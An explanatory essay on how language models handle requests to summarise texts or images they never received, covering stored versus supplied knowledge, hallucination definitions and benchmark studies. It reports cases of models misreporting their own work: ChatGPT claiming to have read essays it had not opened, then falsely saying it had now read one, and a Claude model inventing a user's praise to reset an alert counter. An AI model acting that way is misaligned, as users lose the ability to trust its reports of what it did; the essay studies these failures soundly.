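# Can a language model summarise a text it has not been given? Stored knowledge, reasoning and how hallucination is judged

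## What a model can draw on when asked for a summary

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people often ask them to summarise novels, court judgments, web pages and colleagues' reports. Usually the user supplies the text, but sometimes the model does not receive it because an upload failed, or because the user pasted a link the model could not open or typed only a title. The model may still produce a summary. That summary may be good if the work was in the model's training data, or it may be entirely invented, and a reader who has not seen the original will have trouble telling which.

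### Weights and context

A model splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

A model calculates its answer from its weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers inside the model that training fixes and that stay the same from one request to the next. The context is everything supplied with the request, including instructions, documents, images and the results of any tools. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls the context a "working memory", distinct from the text the model trained on, and counts the answer written so far as part of it.

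Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for ordinary users, explains the facts in a model's weights as a side effect of learning to predict text. A model predicts the word after "the capital of France is" better if its weights hold the answer, so training tends to store the answer there. The facts a model can produce from its weights, with nothing supplied, are its stored knowledge. Researchers also call this parametric knowledge, since "parameters" is another word for weights. The tutorial lists a further source, whatever the model looks up while answering. But a search result can affect the answer only by entering the context, so everything in a summary comes from the weights, the context or both.

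A model's weights hold text much less precisely than its context does. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was part of OpenAI in its early years, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that stored knowledge is only a "hazy recollection" of the training documents. He said a model asked about a book will often give a roughly correct answer, but its answers get much better when the full chapter is pasted in. Patel gave figures for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for about 0.07 bits per token of training text. For each token in its context, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, roughly 35 million times as much.

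Taken literally, the first figure would give a novel the length of *Dracula*, a little over 200,000 tokens, about two kilobytes of the weights, enough for roughly 300 words. That is too low for *Dracula*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, objects that most tokens carry little or no new information, so the compression is less drastic than it sounds. The figure is also an average, and the distribution is very uneven. A famous novel appears in the training text many times, in full, in extracts, and in essays and study guides, and each repetition strengthens what the model retains of it. The model retains nothing of a report that never left its author's computer, or of anything written after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

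Researchers test the two sources separately, using terms from school examinations. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) used the name "closed-book question answering" for a task in which the model gets only the question and has to find the answer in its weights. Most earlier work had used open-book tests, in which the model is given an article containing the answer or can search for one. *NanoKnow* (2026) ran both kinds of test on nanochat, a family of small models, and took the open-book passages from the models' own training data. Every model became much more accurate with the passage in front of it, even though it had already trained on that text. The larger models gained relatively less. Passages written to go with the question helped even more. *NanoKnow* compares those passages to an answer booklet, and the training passages to a textbook.

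### When the text does not arrive

In one invented request, a user asks a model to "Summarise the plot of Bram Stoker's *Dracula*" and attaches nothing. In another, the user asks it to "Summarise the attached report, *Nitrate in the Lower Tamsin Valley: Causes and Remedies*", but the report is unpublished and the attachment has failed to upload.

A model might recall the work itself. This is quite possible for *Dracula*, because it is long out of copyright and many copies are online.

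The model might instead recall adaptations of the work or what other people have written about it. This is harder to spot because the result is usually close to right. In Stoker's *Dracula*, the Count walks around London by day, and two men kill him with knives just before sunset. The idea that sunlight destroys vampires comes from films. A summary in which the Count dies at dawn would show that the model had drawn on the films or on writing about them. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had models summarise classic books from memory. To guard against this error, they asked for a summary of the original book and ruled out any film or television adaptation.

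A third possibility is that the model infers the content from the few details in the request. A title can contain a lot of information, as can a web address, which often includes the words of a headline. One can guess from the title of the nitrate report alone that it deals with a river valley, discusses farming and ends with recommendations.

The model can instead say that it has not received a text. This is a form of abstention, a term that also covers declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge. The model generates an abstention by predicting the next token, as it does all its output. The words "no report is attached" have to be more probable than the opening of a summary, which depends on how the developer trained the model.

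Suppose the model answers both requests by continuing with the most probable summary. For *Dracula*, thousands of documents agree about what happens, so the probable summary mostly matches the true one. For the nitrate report, the weights hold plenty of information about similar reports but none about this one. In the most probable summary, fertiliser run-off is the main cause and the report recommends planting strips of vegetation along the river banks. The real report may identify leaking septic tanks as the cause instead. The model continued the text as its training would suggest, in the same confident prose, in both cases, but for the report it had no stored content to keep the summary accurate. Once the model has written the sentence about fertiliser, that sentence becomes part of the context, so later sentences will tend to build on it.

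The guess might also have been correct. Fertiliser is a common source of nitrate, and if the report did identify it as the cause, a reader checking that sentence against the original would find no error. When the title alone could suggest a sentence, its being correct is therefore only weak evidence that the model was given the text or trained on it.

### Faithful and factual

A sentence in a summary is not faithful if the supplied text does not support it, and not factual if it is false of the world or of the real work. One sentence can have both faults in different parts. Suppose a user supplies an essay on Bram Stoker that wrongly gives London as his birthplace and never mentions when his best-known novel came out, and the model writes, "Bram Stoker, who was born in London, published *Dracula* in 1897." The birthplace is faithful because the essay gives it, but it is not factual, since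 Stoker was born in Dublin. The date is correct, but the model got it from its weights rather than from the essay, so it is not faithful.

The distinction took shape around 2020 in research on automatic summarisation, when systems were far weaker than today's. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) defined a summary as hallucinated if any of its wording was not supported by the input document. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material from the document, while extrinsic hallucinations add material from elsewhere. In one example, a BBC article reports that Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London but does not give the year of the election. One system's summary correctly added that the election was in 2016, which Maynez and colleagues called a factual hallucination.

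To measure how common hallucinations were, they had three trained annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems and by BBC journalists. All three annotators marked words as hallucinated in 73% to 79% of the systems' summaries and in 77% of the journalists'. The journalists' figure is less worrying than it looks, because they had written their sentences as introductions to the articles and included things they knew. By contrast, more than 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations, where they added information that wasn't in the article, were wrong. Only 7.8% of the best system's summaries were unfaithful to the article but factual.

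Maynez and colleagues favoured allowing true additions, because background knowledge can make a summary better, but they noted that the field had no consensus on the point. The choice of standard matters even more when no text was supplied, because the summary then has nothing to be faithful to. Taken literally, the 2020 definition would count a perfect plot summary of *Dracula* from memory as entirely hallucinated, while a test of factuality alone would count it as correct. "Hallucination" generally means content stated as fact without support, but studies differ on whether the support has to come from the supplied text or from the world, so any scoring rule has to settle that before its scores mean much. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of public tests of factual accuracy, keeps separate scores for answers from stored knowledge ("Parametric"), answers tied to a supplied document ("Grounding"),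 tasks with web search, and tasks with images. It then averages all four into a single headline figure, which cannot show whether a model is better at recalling facts or at keeping to a supplied document.

### A reasoning engine or a store of facts

If a model's recall is vague but its use of supplied text is precise, an obvious remedy is to stop relying on recall. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, introduced this idea to the public in March 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. In ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), he described the company's models as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database". He conceded that they can also act as a fact database, but said that this is not what makes them special.

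Dan Shipper argued the case two weeks later in *GPT-4 Is a Reasoning Engine* (2023), published in Every, the online publication he co-founded. When he asked GPT-4 who he was, it said he had co-founded two companies that he had no part in founding. A version of ChatGPT with web search got his biography right. Since the underlying model was the same, Shipper concluded that GPT-4 had lacked information, and that progress would depend as much on giving models the right knowledge at the right time as on improving their reasoning.

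The example supports the practical advice, but it is weaker evidence for Shipper's larger claim that training on the internet mostly improves a model's reasoning and not how much it knows. Stored knowledge about a little-known person is bound to be poor, but the same model would not have needed a search to say who wrote *Dracula*. The example also doesn't show how much stored knowledge GPT-4 was using when it read the search results. To pick a founder out of a web page, a model has to have learned what companies and founders are.

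Altman later went further. At a conference in 2025, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman*, he described the ideal as "a very tiny model" with superhuman reasoning, a trillion tokens of context and access to every tool imaginable. It would hardly matter whether the model itself contained the relevant knowledge, and using models as databases was "sort of ridiculous". He said OpenAI was not about to ship such a model. Karpathy wants something similar, which he calls a "cognitive core". He told Patel that a model does two unrelated things in training. It picks up knowledge, and it becomes intelligent by absorbing the patterns of problem-solving in the text. He suspects that the knowledge hinders models, because they rely on it when they face something the internet does not contain.

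Others think that reasoning is learned from stored facts and continues to depend on them. Mowshowitz predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong. He accepts that carrying unneeded information uses computing power, but doubts that knowledge is ever much of a handicap, and compares a clever model stripped of knowledge to a bright young person who still makes foolish decisions. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that people learn a technique from concrete examples and only later apply it in general. In a model, the technique may still depend on those examples, so that removing them removes the technique too. He adds that good reasoning may need broad abstractions, such as "animal" as well as "dog", and that a small model may not have room for them. Goedecke hopes he is wrong, because he thinks it is wasteful to run an email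 query through the weights that store the order of the kings of England, and he would prefer strong models to run on ordinary phones.

Both sides agree that a model learns to reason from text. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced which training documents most influenced a model's answers to simple mathematical problems, and often found documents that demonstrate a procedure with a formula or code. Answers to different problems of the same type tended to depend on the same documents, whereas the answer to each factual question depended on a mostly different set. These findings concern how a model learns a skill. The two sides disagree about whether the model can then use that skill without the particulars it learned it from.

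### Three senses of separability

Separability is the claim that reasoning can be separated from stored knowledge. People make this claim about a network's weights, about a model's performance, and about models that could be built, and an answer for one does not settle the others. A network might keep facts and reasoning in the same weights and still solve a puzzle about imaginary people as well as one about real people. Engineers might build a model that separates reasoning from stored knowledge even if no existing model does.

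We can test separability in behaviour by giving a model the same reasoning task twice, once where its stored facts could help and once where they cannot, and comparing the scores. *SynthWorlds* (2025) does this with two collections of documents that have identical structure, one about real things and one in which what the model learned about the real world is useless. The questions require the same steps in both. *SynthWorlds* calls the difference in score the knowledge advantage gap, which would be zero if reasoning were fully separable in behaviour.

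Separability in the network is the claim that some of a model's weights recall facts and others reason, so that one could in principle disable the first and leave the second intact. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) starts from the contrary diagnosis, which it calls parameter entanglement. On this view, the same weights hold both particular facts and general reasoning, and a model uses capacity to memorise that Paris is the capital of France when it could use that capacity for logic.

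Separability in design is the question of whether one can train a model to reason while keeping most facts elsewhere, to be fetched when needed. Such models have not been built yet, or exist only as experiments. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) proposes storing knowledge in an external memory bank and reasoning with a model that has a small context window and retrieves only what it needs. Altman's ideal also moves the facts outside the model, but into an enormous context. The paper argues that large context windows are part of the problem, because a model that learns to reason over so much text at once is more likely to overfit to coincidental patterns in it.

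## Summaries of web pages and papers the model could not open

In early 2023 ChatGPT could not open web pages, so a pasted link gave it only the text of the address. Many users asked for summaries of linked pages anyway, and ChatGPT often produced them. *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), gives the example of a request to list the processors on a Microsoft page whose address ends in "windows-11-22h2-supported-intel-processors". ChatGPT produced a list. The address showed what the page was about, and the model's weights stored a lot of information about Intel processors.

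### Guessing from the address

Willison then made up addresses for four nonexistent articles in the style of Ars Technica, a technology news site, and asked ChatGPT to summarise each one. The first headline said Taylor Swift was secretly a panda, and the second said she had discovered a new breed of panda. ChatGPT declined to summarise either, saying they were fictional. The third address, dated March 2023, had a headline about Swift arguing for science education, and ChatGPT declined again, saying the article was from the future. The fourth had the same headline but was dated March 2021, and ChatGPT wrote a full summary. According to the summary, Swift had tweeted her thanks to science teachers during a National Science Teaching Association conference, and the article recalled her support for the 2017 March for Science.

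The last two addresses differ by a single digit. Each link got only one reply, so chance may have played some part, but ChatGPT gave the date as its reason for declining the third, so it was apparently estimating whether such an article could exist.

The refusals made Willison wonder for a moment whether OpenAI had added web access after all. A program that summarises sensible links and turns down silly ones behaves much like one that checks whether the page exists. But none of the three refusals mentioned that ChatGPT could not open links. It would presumably have turned down a genuine article with a silly headline too, and the "future" it objected to was the month in which Willison was writing. Its replies about its own abilities were also unreliable. When he gave it a link to a Google document that anyone with the address could read, it asked him for the text or "a publicly accessible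 link", which it could not have opened either.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, was inconsistent. Given the Microsoft link, it replied that it could not reach live websites, named four generations of Intel processors that Windows 11 supported as of its training data, and referred Willison to the page for the exact list. That is a good way to answer from stored knowledge, because the reader can see where the answer came from. But given the 2021 Swift link, GPT-4 summarised an opinion piece that Swift had supposedly written for Ars Technica. The earlier model had described the same link as a news report about a tweet. Willison could find no pattern in which links GPT-4 refused.

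Microsoft's Bing chatbot handled the same link better. It could read copies of pages that the Bing search engine had stored, but it found none for this address. It then searched for the words in the address, replied that the article was not available, and offered some facts about Swift from other sources.

Willison suggested that readers who still believed ChatGPT was reading their links take a URL it had apparently read, add words to it so that it no longer leads to a page, and ask again. This is a simple absent-text test, in which the request refers to a missing document. Running it requires no knowledge of how the model works.

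### Why a browsing tool did not end the problem

A few weeks after that post, OpenAI gave ChatGPT an experimental browsing mode, which displayed a notice when it had opened a page. But in May 2024 Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, pasted in the address of one of his own articles, and ChatGPT 4o replied with an entirely invented summary. In *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, Willison (2024) points out that The Verge's robots.txt, a file that sets out which automated visitors may fetch a site's pages, barred ChatGPT's browsing tool from the whole site. Willison thought ChatGPT should plainly have replied that it could not open the page.

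A browsing tool is software that runs outside the model. The model requests a page, the software tries to download it, and the result goes into the context. If the result contains the article, the model can summarise it like any pasted text. If not, the model can still guess the article's content from its weights and the address, as it could without the tool. The context may also include an error message, which makes a reply such as "the page did not load" more likely but does not guarantee one.

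Some failures produce no error. A site may return a login form or a cookie notice instead of the article, and the software counts the download as a success. In other cases the model never uses the tool. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* looks at a question about current events that ChatGPT got wrong for reporters at Wired. The error probably occurred because ChatGPT had not searched the web, rather than because of that version's September 2024 knowledge cutoff. When other researchers asked the same question in January 2026, two days after the US attack on Caracas, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in so short a time.

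Browsing also made invented summaries harder to recognise. In March 2023, anyone who knew that ChatGPT was offline could discount any summary it gave of a linked page. Once it could open some pages, readers had to check whether it had opened the one being summarised.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In *Diabolus Ex Machina*, the writer Amanda Guinzburg (2025) published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to link in a letter to an agent. She began to suspect it was not reading them when it quoted lines she had not written and appeared to open links that did not work. The Ink's *Trickster chatbots, heretics in charge, seeing the light* (2025) quotes ChatGPT's eventual reply: "I didn't read the piece, and I pretended I had." ChatGPT added that it had relied on the title, her earlier pieces and a little metadata.

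That reply is not proof, because a confession is the likely continuation after an accusation, whether or not it is true. The dead links are better evidence, because ChatGPT could not have received any text through them. For any essay whose link did work, the invented quotations suggest that ChatGPT had not read it, but do not prove it.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the technology, described the exchange in *LLMs* as "lie after lie". Whether "lie" is the right word depends on whether something inside the model registered that the page was missing, and nobody can tell that from screenshots.

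*When The Oracle Lies* describes how another newsletter writer, after reading about a similar conversation, gave ChatGPT 4o a link to his own essay, "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank", which shares its title with a 1984 television film. The link led first to an intermediate page that hid the article. ChatGPT replied that it had "pulled the article" and praised his discussion of the film, which the essay never mentions. When he objected, it apologised for guessing from the title, said it had now read the real essay, and summarised a reflection on grief for his dead brother, though he has never had a brother. When he pasted in the full text, ChatGPT gave an acceptable, if flattering, summary of the essay, which is about how empty it can feel to have AI build an app in an instant.

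This is the clearest of the recent cases because the model and the title stayed the same, and the app appeared in the summary only once the model had the text. The first invented summary seems to have drawn on the film. The second, produced after the writer had ruled out the film, seems to have taken "overdrawn" and "memory" as metaphors for emotional exhaustion. The browsing tool was at least partly working, because the first reply cited Wikipedia, YouTube and the writer's own newsletter, and these citations made a wrong summary look researched. When ChatGPT apologised, it was probably right that it had guessed from the title, but it falsely stated in the same reply that it had now read the essay, which is another reason not to rely on the confession Guinzburg received.

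By late 2026, ChatGPT could still make mistakes after reporting that it had failed to open a page. In *An Epistemic Failure*, Rob Tow (2026) describes asking it to look through 187 documents on his own website and suggest questions that might interest visitors. ChatGPT opened some of the pages and reported that others were inaccessible, which was the abstention Willison had wanted in 2024. But it then suggested that the site was blocking crawlers and gave advice that covered the documents it had not opened.

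Tow runs the server, so he could check this explanation. He had Claude request all 187 pages as an anonymous visitor, and every one loaded with the right text. His server blocks some crawlers, but it blocks them from every page and lets OpenAI's through, so it could not have withheld two documents and served the rest. After Tow challenged it repeatedly, ChatGPT found one of the missing documents by another route. Tow's and ChatGPT's accounts therefore agree that ChatGPT did not have the text of these pages when it gave its advice. It is still unknown why the fetches failed, because outsiders can see too little of OpenAI's retrieval system to tell.

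Tow also reports measurements published in August 2026 by researchers at RESONEO, a search-marketing firm. ChatGPT opened 759 of the 61,332 pages its searches found, or about one in eighty. For many of the others, it had only a snippet, the sentence or two of a page that a search engine shows with a result. It cited 14.9% of the results that came without a snippet and 8.2% of those that had one. Some of its links matched no search result, and the researchers suspect that the model wrote them from its weights. A citation in such an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model had read the page.

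A further case cannot be settled. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) reports that in April 2026 he asked Claude to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of poems about environmental change that community groups in Manchester and Bristol wrote in workshops. It does not deal with memory or contain the 27% figure. The summary also misdated the paper to 2019.

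Illingworth does not say whether he attached the paper, pasted a link or typed the title. The wrong year is a hint that the text was missing, since published papers normally carry their date, but models also make mistakes like this with a document in the context. The finding is also not an obvious guess from the title, which is about using poetry to talk to underserved audiences about environmental change. If he attached the paper, Claude added a false result to a text it had been given; otherwise, it should have replied that it had nothing to summarise. Without knowing what he supplied, we cannot count the case as an example of either fault.

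### Why a familiar name may start a summary

None of these reports explains why a model sometimes replies that it cannot see a page and at other times makes up the contents. A possible explanation comes from interpretability research, which studies the activity inside a network to learn how it produces its output. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answer or decline a question about a person. They studied "features", patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Michael Jordan or an unfamiliar name. They could strengthen or weaken a feature to test whether it affected the answer.

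Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. One group of features, labelled "can't answer", made the model more likely to apologise. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activated this group, so the model refused by default. Batkin's name did not suppress the group. Jordan's name activated a second group, for known people and known answers, which suppressed the first, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random, even chess.

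The default appears to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When the researchers had the same model continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "pickleball".

The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the model lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a well-known one on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined that question as well. It seems to have answered only because it recognised Karpathy's name.

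This account is incomplete even for questions about people. The researchers had to push features far beyond their usual levels to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* repeated part of the work on a small open model from Google. Adding Jordan's features at double strength to a sentence about Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top prediction, which fits the idea that familiarity can lead a model to invent an answer. But this version of Gemma had no assistant training and no default refusal to suppress. Removing the 4,697 features specific to Jordan harmed the model's answer about him no more than removing 4,697 random features, so the experiment found no compact mechanism like the one in Claude.

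Anthropic's experiments did not involve missing pages, so applying them to links and titles is an inference. A famous name or a familiar title might suppress the "can't answer" signal, so that the model begins a summary although it has no text. The essay that shared its title with a film fits this explanation well. Willison's panda links fit it badly, because ChatGPT did not summarise them even though they contained the same famous names as the link it did summarise. If familiarity plays a part, an implausible headline must be able to override it. A model may also register a missing document through quite different features from those it uses for a missing fact. One could test the inference by leaving documents out on purpose. If it is right, models should invent summaries more often for a missing report about a famous company than for one about an obscure river valley.

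## Tests in which the document or image is deliberately left out

When ChatGPT summarised a linked page, outsiders had to infer from the reply whether it had received the text. Researchers can avoid that problem by leaving the material out themselves and counting how often a model points out that something is missing.

### Attachments that nobody attached

Anthropic tests its own models on absent text and publishes the results in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that it issues with new models. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes 500 incomplete prompts. Some mention a missing attachment, some contain an unfilled template placeholder, and some refer to an earlier conversation that never happened. The model should ask for what is missing, and Anthropic counts it as a hallucination if the model makes it up. Another 500 prompts ask a model without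 tools to do something that needs them, such as running code or reading a file.

The April card gives the scores only in a chart, whose caption calls them hallucination rates. That would make Mythos Preview the worst model tested, but Anthropic writes in the accompanying text that it hallucinated least. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, interprets the scores as the share of responses without hallucinations, with 93.8% for Mythos Preview on the incomplete prompts and 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the earlier models. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 supports this interpretation, as it labels the measure "non-hallucination rate" and gives Mythos Preview 94%.

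Mythos 5 did worse, at 82%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92% and Opus 4.8 scored 91%. Mythos 5 invented the missing material for about 90 of the 500 prompts, and Mythos Preview for about 30. Anthropic says this is because Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline, which gained it correct answers on factual questions but lowered its score on this test.

That explanation seems incomplete. On most of Anthropic's closed-book factual tests, Mythos Preview gave wrong answers about as often as Mythos 5, but it invented missing material only a third as often. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no score for the incomplete prompts, but it reports an audit in which other models put each Claude model through about 4,100 simulated investigations. Mythos 5.1 invented or misrepresented files, tool results and earlier messages significantly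 less than previous models did, even though it abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. A model can apparently become more willing to answer from stored knowledge without also inventing its input more often.

Inventions of this kind still happen occasionally in real work. In one session inside Anthropic, Fable 5.1 was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It invented a message, "well done Claude!", from a user whose name it had also made up, and reset the counter. Anthropic found erratic behaviour of this sort in fewer than 0.001% of the responses it monitored.

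Anthropic chose incomplete prompts on which an older model, Opus 4.6, tended to hallucinate. The 82% score therefore describes performance on hard cases, and none of the scores on these prompts estimates how often a model invents a missing attachment in ordinary use. The scores are also not broken down by whether the missing document's subject is famous or obscure, so they cannot show whether a familiar name makes a model more likely to start a summary.

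### Pictures that were never sent

Many current models also accept images, and researchers can leave out an image in the same way. In 2025 OpenAI deleted the images from a set of questions about charts, and its o3 model reportedly still answered 86.7% of the time.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested more models on a wider range of pictures. Their question set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories that include brain scans, bird photographs and number plates. They sent the questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with no image. They call a confident description of an absent image a mirage. GPT-5 judged the responses and counted one as a mirage if it neither mentioned that the image was missing nor expressed any uncertainty.

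Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average across the categories. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Three models asked to identify the same absent celestial object answered Mars, Saturn and the Moon respectively. Gemini 3 Pro said there were exactly 98 people in a crowd. Each of these replies would look normal to a reader who did not know that the picture was missing.

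Anthropic's later models did far better when attachments were missing, but they were tested on different questions, so the gap does not measure progress.

The wording around a question made a large difference. When Asadi and colleagues added a type of instruction common in evaluations, telling the model to base its statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat apps detected missing images more often than the same models did through an API, the interface that lets developers build a model into their own software. But adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the start of the request removed the apps' advantage.

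This line is false, which might partly excuse the model, but it imitates the notes that software adds to a request when a user attaches a picture. If the software writes the note and the upload then fails, the model receives the same false information.

The content of the mirages matters most in medicine. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any image but again adding a false note that one file was attached. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered them. Melanoma came up often, as did a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The likely reason is the same as for the invented nitrate report, since most text about medical images discusses something wrong with the patient.

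### High scores without the images

A mirage can also be correct. Developers measure how well models understand pictures with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, and many of the questions turn out to be answerable without the picture. To measure this, Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

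MMMU-Pro is a benchmark of 1,730 university-level questions in 30 subjects. GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of them (829) correctly without the images and 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is the first percentage divided by the second, or 63%. Across six benchmarks and four models, the scores averaged 70% to 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

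These figures are easy to overinterpret because the mirage score includes lucky guesses. Each MMMU-Pro question in this study had four possible answers, so random guessing would get 25% right. Divided by GPT-5.1's 76.0% accuracy with images, that would give a mirage score of 33%. Subtracting 25 points from GPT-5.1's accuracy both with and without images lowers its score from 63% to 45%. The problem is worse on VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, because random guessing gets half of them right.

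Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Their own results from a later experiment do not support this. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 37.9% correctly without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. The images also contributed more than half of its accuracy on MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscopy. The general finding still holds, since 37.9% is well above the 20% expected from random choice among five answers.

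In a more extreme demonstration, Asadi and colleagues took a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from this training, it beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

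The model would be useless with a real patient's X-ray, because it was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source as the benchmark and learned which answers tend to be right for questions of a certain form. The result is strong evidence that the benchmark's questions give away their answers. It is weaker evidence about how general-purpose models reach their answers, because they have not been trained as intensively on such questions, though they may have had some of this training. When given no images, Gemini 3 Pro did better on two benchmarks if the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that its weights store some information about the benchmarks.

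Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. Many of the deleted questions may have been sound, because luck plays a large part in which ones are removed. If three programs each chose at random among five answers, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions.

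The models answered none of the 428 questions left in MMMU-Pro correctly without the images but scored 67% to 73% with them, so they must have been using the images. On the 240 questions left in MicroVQA, they scored only 15% to 23% with the images, about the same as random choice. These may be the hardest questions, but the images did little to help with them.

One experiment tested whether a model behaves differently when told that the image is missing. GPT-5.1 answered the same questions without images, both with no notice and with an instruction saying that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. It was less accurate on all three benchmarks with the instruction. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was higher without the instruction in 23 subjects, higher with it in five, and the same in two.

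Asadi and colleagues infer that a model has at least two ways of working without an image. They suggest that when it proceeds as if the image were there, it uses hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when openly guessing. That is possible, but the experiment tested only one model, and the added instruction changed more than the model's information. It also asked for a written reason, and it followed a prompt that still told the model to answer from the provided image. Benchmark designers often look for questions that do not need their image by asking a model to guess. A safer conclusion is that this method will miss some of those questions.

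### When a form demands an answer

In the benchmark tests, the multiple-choice prompts told the model that it "MUST select exactly one answer", so a model that picked one was partly following instructions. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) examined this pressure to answer separately by keeping the question fixed and changing only the answer format.

The main test used 40 invented social media posts. Each came with engagement figures, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The model had to describe how people were reacting, which nobody could know. In one version it answered in a few sentences of prose. In another it filled in a form in JSON, a format of named fields that other software can read, and every field accepted an answer such as "insufficient_evidence". In the last version every field was compulsory and had no such option, so the model had to choose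 a sentiment from a fixed list, name several themes and supply a representative quotation.

Usman tested thirteen models, nine of them open models that anyone can download. The table gives the share of responses in which each model made up a reaction.

| Model | Prose | Form with an escape | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
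| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B (open) | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B (open) | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

For GPT-5.5, the format was clearly the cause of the invented reactions, since nothing else had changed. It invented a reaction once in 40 attempts when answering in prose, never when the form offered a way to avoid giving one, and every time when it didn't.

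For most of the other models, the form only made an existing fault somewhat worse. Usman emphasises that ten of the thirteen models invented reactions 100% of the time when the fields were required, but nine of those ten already did so in at least 65% of their prose answers, and three did so in all of them. Claude Haiku invented reactions in about half of its prose answers, but it refused the compulsory form all 40 times and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields honestly.

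The 100% figures also need careful interpretation because the form required a sentiment and any valid sentiment counted as an invention. A model could avoid inventing one only by breaking the format, and software that expects JSON would treat Haiku's honest refusals as errors. With required fields, the test therefore measures whether a model keeps to the format or avoids inventing an answer when it cannot do both. An explicit instruction not to infer sentiment did not change the outcome in four of the six models that Usman tested further, though each model had only ten trials.

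A second test used 20 customer-support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it answered in prose or had an escape, but it invented something every time when the fields were required. It chose a sentiment for the customer, such as "frustrated", in all 20 tickets. It never invented a quotation, and used that field, which accepted any text, to report that no quote was available. The three Claude models invented nothing in any format, and that includes Sonnet, which had made up reactions to 90% of the posts. When the tickets included a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals were not due to general caution.

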